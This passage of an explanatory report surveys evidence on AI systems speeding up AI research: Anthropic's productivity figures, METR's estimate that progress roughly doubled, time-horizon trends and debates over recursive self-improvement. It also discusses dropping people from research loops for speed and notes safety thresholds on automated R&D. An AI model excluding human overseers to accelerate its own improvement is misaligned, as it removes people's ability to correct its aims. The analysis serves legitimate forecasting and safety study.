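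Writing a good test can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, who spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the system's goals before it produced valid solutions.

### Goals, checking and the case for working together

Researchers disagree about how soon AI could do this part of the work. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, Schlak (2026) interviewed Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI. Yang said that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI is not good enough at judging its own results. He called verification "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems." If a system cannot tell whether a change is good, its self-improvement loop may stop after one round.

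Jeff Clune, who helped create both the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, told Schlak that solutions exist for all the obstacles and only need refining. He put the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. Clune has a financial interest in the question because he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised more than $650 million to build such a system. Schlak reported in July 2026 that no AI could yet create a complete, improved copy of itself.

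Weston and Foerster think researchers should instead aim for what they call co-improvement, in which people and AI would choose problems, design experiments and interpret results together. Developers would train and test models specifically for this collaboration. Weston and Foerster expect it to produce superintelligence sooner than full automation would, because people and AI are currently good at different things. They also think it would be safer, since people could correct the aims at every stage.

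AlphaEvolve supports the claim about speed, at least for now, because experts supplied aims and constraints that the system lacked. Hyperagents count against it, since they did about as well on new kinds of task as a system that people had adapted by hand. Weston and Foerster, who also co-wrote *Hyperagents*, offer no experiment that compares the two approaches. They expect AI to overtake people in more and more kinds of work. As that happens, waiting for people would take up a larger share of the time, and a team that wanted only speed would have more and more reason to leave them out.

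## 2025–2026: AI systems doing the work of building their successors

Most self-rewriting programs change only their scaffold, because training a new model is too expensive for an experiment. The companies that train the largest models can afford it, and they now use current models to write code, run experiments and monitor training for the next ones. People still set the goals, but earlier research successes should be speeding up research at these companies if steps 2 and 3 of the deferral argument hold in practice.

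### What Anthropic measured

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic published measurements from inside the company. Merged code is code that it has accepted into its shared codebase.

| Measure | Earlier | Spring 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Under 5% (before February 2025) | Over 80% |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 1 (2024) | 8 |
| Research staff's own estimate of their output, compared with having no AI | | 4 times |
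| Claude's speed-up of a small training program | 3 times (May 2025) | 52 times |

None of these figures measures how fast AI is improving. Some lines of code take much more work than others, and an engineer who types less still has to decide what to build and check the result. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by the following spring.

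The fourfold figure is the median answer from 130 research staff whom Anthropic polled in March 2026 about the model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, because programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the question was and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had similarly criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

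For the last measure in the table, Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a gain in real training, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code is. When AlphaEvolve worked on Gemini's training code, which was already in heavy use at Google, the saving was 1%.

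### From faster work to faster progress

Even an accurate figure for one kind of work overstates the gain for the whole. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes

1/((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. Suppose that 80% of a 100-day research project becomes ten times faster. That part now takes 8 days and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 28 days and runs 3.6 times faster.

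People now spend most of the project's time on the part that AI did not speed up. Doubling the speed of AI's part would raise the overall speedup only from 3.6 times to 4.2, and no further increase in that speed could raise it above 5. If AI instead took over half of the remaining work, at the same tenfold speed, the overall speedup would rise to 5.3.

At Anthropic, Claude produces so much code that human review has already become a bottleneck. Claude now does part of the review too, as an automated reviewer that reads proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic found in a retrospective analysis that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

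Progress also requires more than faster labour, and Cotra (2026) works through the other requirements in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In a simple model that gives equal weight to labour and computing power for experiments, algorithmic progress speeds up only by the square root of the gain in labour. New models also improve because developers train them with more computing power, as well as with better algorithms. If the two have contributed equally in the past and computing power keeps growing at its old pace, the overall speed-up is the average of the algorithmic speed-up and 1.

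| Case | Research labour | Algorithms | Overall progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% of the work becomes ten times faster | 3.6 times | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's poll is right | 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Overall progress doubles | 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |

The equal split is a rough estimate. If algorithms have contributed two thirds of past progress, they need to improve only 2.5 times as fast to double the overall pace, which requires research labour to speed up about sixfold.

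### METR's estimate of the overall pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. A small METR team spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 of its staff and studied data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

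METR estimated that scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

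It is harder to say how much of this is due to AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. If the credit can simply be divided this way, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

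Readers cannot check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from other AI developers. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, calculated that doubling overall progress would require a four- to ninefold gain in labour. She raised the figure to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic staff informally put their own gain at about 12. The match is encouraging, but staff may be overestimating again. A tenfold gain here means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which Cotra thinks is worth much more than hiring ten times as many people.

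Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace that research sustained before AI contributed much to it. In August the company stated in a public document that AI had sped up the work, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document put this less confidently, with a central estimate just under two and the possibility that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

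### Fixes that waited for Claude

Anthropic's staff also use Claude for work that nobody would otherwise have done, including "long-deferred cleanup". In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors in an API (the interface through which programs send each other requests) a thousand times rarer. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years, or about one and a quarter working days per fix, which is believable for bugs in other people's code.

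This figure comes closer than the others to a direct test of deferral. People left a job undone, and a later system did it in a small fraction of the time they would have needed. An engineer who had started in April 2022 would have finished no sooner than Claude, even if all the faulty code had already existed.

The four years are one engineer's estimate, though, and Anthropic did not save that time, because it would not have spent four years on the work. The benefit is fewer errors. Requests kept failing until the fix was made, and Anthropic does not report how long that went on.

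The job was also unusually easy to postpone, because the errors did not delay Anthropic in training a system that could fix them. Slow training code would have delayed that system. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a team can safely leave a task to the system if postponing it does not delay the handover.

Claude did not start out slow either. By 2026 Anthropic's engineers had spent years building the code that trains and runs it, and it ran on some of the fastest chips available. If the 800 fixes took Claude all of April, a version running at a hundredth of the speed would have needed more than eight years, twice as long as a person would have taken.

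The same is true of the small training program. A 52-fold speed-up would more than make up for the tenfold slowdown that Goertzel was willing to accept in Novamente's schemas, and would leave code with a hundredfold slowdown only about twice as slow as it should be. That is strong evidence that a later system can recover speed in a small, well-tested program. But Claude was already running at full speed and was speeding up a separate program, whereas the deferral argument requires the slow program to speed itself up.

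The fixes repaired existing code and the speed-ups preserved what the training program did, so both jobs had clear tests of success. Neither involved redesign, and they provide little evidence of whether Claude could have corrected a bad choice of architecture.

### Optimising now or waiting for the next model

Anthropic doesn't say how its staff divide their effort between speeding up current code and leaving it for a better model, or whether anyone postponed the 800 fixes on purpose. But its figures for the small training program allow a rough estimate of how much is lost by waiting.

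Suppose a team had such a program in May 2025 and wanted to run it continuously. It could spend a day making the program four times faster by hand, or leave it alone until Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. Over those 11 months, the tuned program would do 44 months of work at the original speed, while the untouched one would do 11. Even if Mythos Preview then brought both to the same speed, the day of tuning would have gained 33 months of computing at the original speed. A quick optimisation can therefore be worthwhile even when the team knows a later model will make it redundant.

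Postponing a large engineering job can get it done sooner. The earlier advice on postponing engineering-heavy research assumed that AI halves coding time every year. On that assumption, a lone engineer with four years of fixes to make would finish soonest by waiting about 18 months and then working for 17, which takes 35 months in total instead of 48. But if eight engineers could share the work evenly and finish in six months, waiting would only delay it. Deferral therefore makes the most sense when a job is long, hard to divide and not urgent.

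A plan to leave optimisation to a later model also depends on that model being good at it. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published in November. The company's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a model after its training). Inference code helps to determine how fast and how cheaply a model runs, so a designer who put off optimisation would hope to leave this work to the system. A laboratory that did so in late 2026 would still have needed people for most of the complex tasks.

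Some researchers spent as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, according to Udinmwen. This spending shows how much a laboratory will pay to have work done now, although a later model might do it for less.

### Longer tasks on benchmarks and at work

METR's time horizons are the usual evidence that models are taking on bigger jobs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, on tasks that mostly involve software. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

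A tenfold increase in time horizon does not always represent the same improvement in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them half an hour, but above half an hour difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The horizon of Claude models rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to about an hour and a half in early 2025, a range that includes much of the easier jump. Some of that rapid growth may therefore reflect the choice of scale.

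The doubling time seems reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the estimates of how long each task takes a person, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would make them 2.3 times longer or shorter. METR may also have given the harder tasks to better people, a possible bias that remains untested.

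The larger doubt is whether success on these tasks carries over to ordinary research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google reported about their own staff's work, using an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. For the same models, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the leading models on 1 September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which works out to about 12 minutes.

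Naam's critics suggested that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. If a fifth of the tasks in a set have no solution, even a perfect agent cannot score above 80%. The critics also suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. This could matter because the acceleration METR found was at Anthropic, which has published much less data of this kind than OpenAI.

Agents that can complete only short tasks with 80% reliability can still do useful work on longer ones. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. If a two-hour task consisted of ten separate 12-minute steps, each with an 80% chance of success, an agent would complete all ten only 11% of the time. The agents therefore either recover from many of their mistakes or do some long tasks easily and fail at almost all attempts at others. In the second case,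 a laboratory could automate much of its research by learning which tasks to give them.

Two months earlier, in September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The figures above help in interpreting this milestone, because an agent can meet that description and still fail more than half of much shorter tasks when it works alone.

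### Choosing what to work on

Developers have improved models fastest on work that a computer can check, because they can train models by trial and error on thousands of problems and reward the right answers. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three measures of ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, a test of machine-learning problems that models take without external tools, but there was too little early data to rule one out.

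METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and the METR researchers who graded the designs considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did badly on open-ended tasks.

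A self-improving system has to do something close to designing a good test. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve and Claude's speed-up task, people decided what counted as an improvement. A system that cannot write its own tests can keep optimising, but it will struggle to redesign itself, because nobody has specified what a better design should be able to do.

Anthropic has tried to measure AI models' research judgement directly. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which knew how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. The best Claude model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

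Those were moments when the researcher had done badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, models won only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model that won 64% of the first and 20% of the second would beat the researcher 42% of the time. That is a respectable rate for a junior colleague, but a laboratory that always followed the model would choose the worse step more often than not. The rise from 51% to 64% matters more, provided that a Claude judge doesn't simply favour newer Claude models.

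In another experiment, Claude agents ran a whole project on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on the share of a performance gap they closed. Two researchers had closed 23% of it in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing. They proposed and tested every hypothesis themselves, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so it was less of an advance than it seemed from the score.

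Anthropic argues that AI can automate most of what drives AI progress, and that it may not need much judgement to do so. Its reasoning is that ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Hanson used a similar view of progress to argue against a sudden takeoff.

### A faster pace or an accelerating one

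METR's findings at Anthropic went beyond what some close observers had expected. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz thought these observers should not have been surprised, since six weeks earlier Anthropic itself had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

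Forecasts of time horizons have a more mixed record. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra then judged her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR's November figure of up to 27 hours was only slightly above her median, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

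A doubled pace could be the start of an acceleration or a single step up. A company that automated 80% of its research and then got no further would see progress speed up only once. Cotra notes that even holding the new pace takes a growing contribution from AI, because ideas get harder to find. Suppose that algorithms now improve ninefold a year instead of threefold, that the return to research effort is 1, and that labour and computing power count equally. Research effort must then grow ninefold a year. If staff and chips only triple each year, AI's multiplier on each researcher's work must grow ninefold a year to keep progress from slowing. Several years at double the old pace would therefore be much better evidence of strong feedback than one year.

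*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates the loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson concluded that the first link was much stronger than he had thought. The evidence on the second was weaker. Progress had already roughly doubled without running into a shortage of computing power, which counts against the most pessimistic views of that bottleneck, but a shortage could still slow progress later.

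Davidson thought the third link also looked somewhat stronger, because new training methods had made progress easier. But Anthropic's supply of chips was growing throughout, and some algorithms may work only at larger scales. The doubling therefore does not test what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, which is the condition for a software-only explosion. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

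Others expect the remaining steps to take longer. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Matthew Barnett, co-founder of Mechanize, on "data and compute bottlenecks", and Arun Rao of UCLA, who thought the process would take longer than Anthropic expects. By contrast, Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to automating it fully by the end of that year. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

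Davidson treated those dates and the strength of the loop as separate questions. METR's report made him much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. If the third link weakens as new ideas get harder to find, or the second weakens as experiments compete for chips, a laboratory could automate all of its research and still see progress level off.
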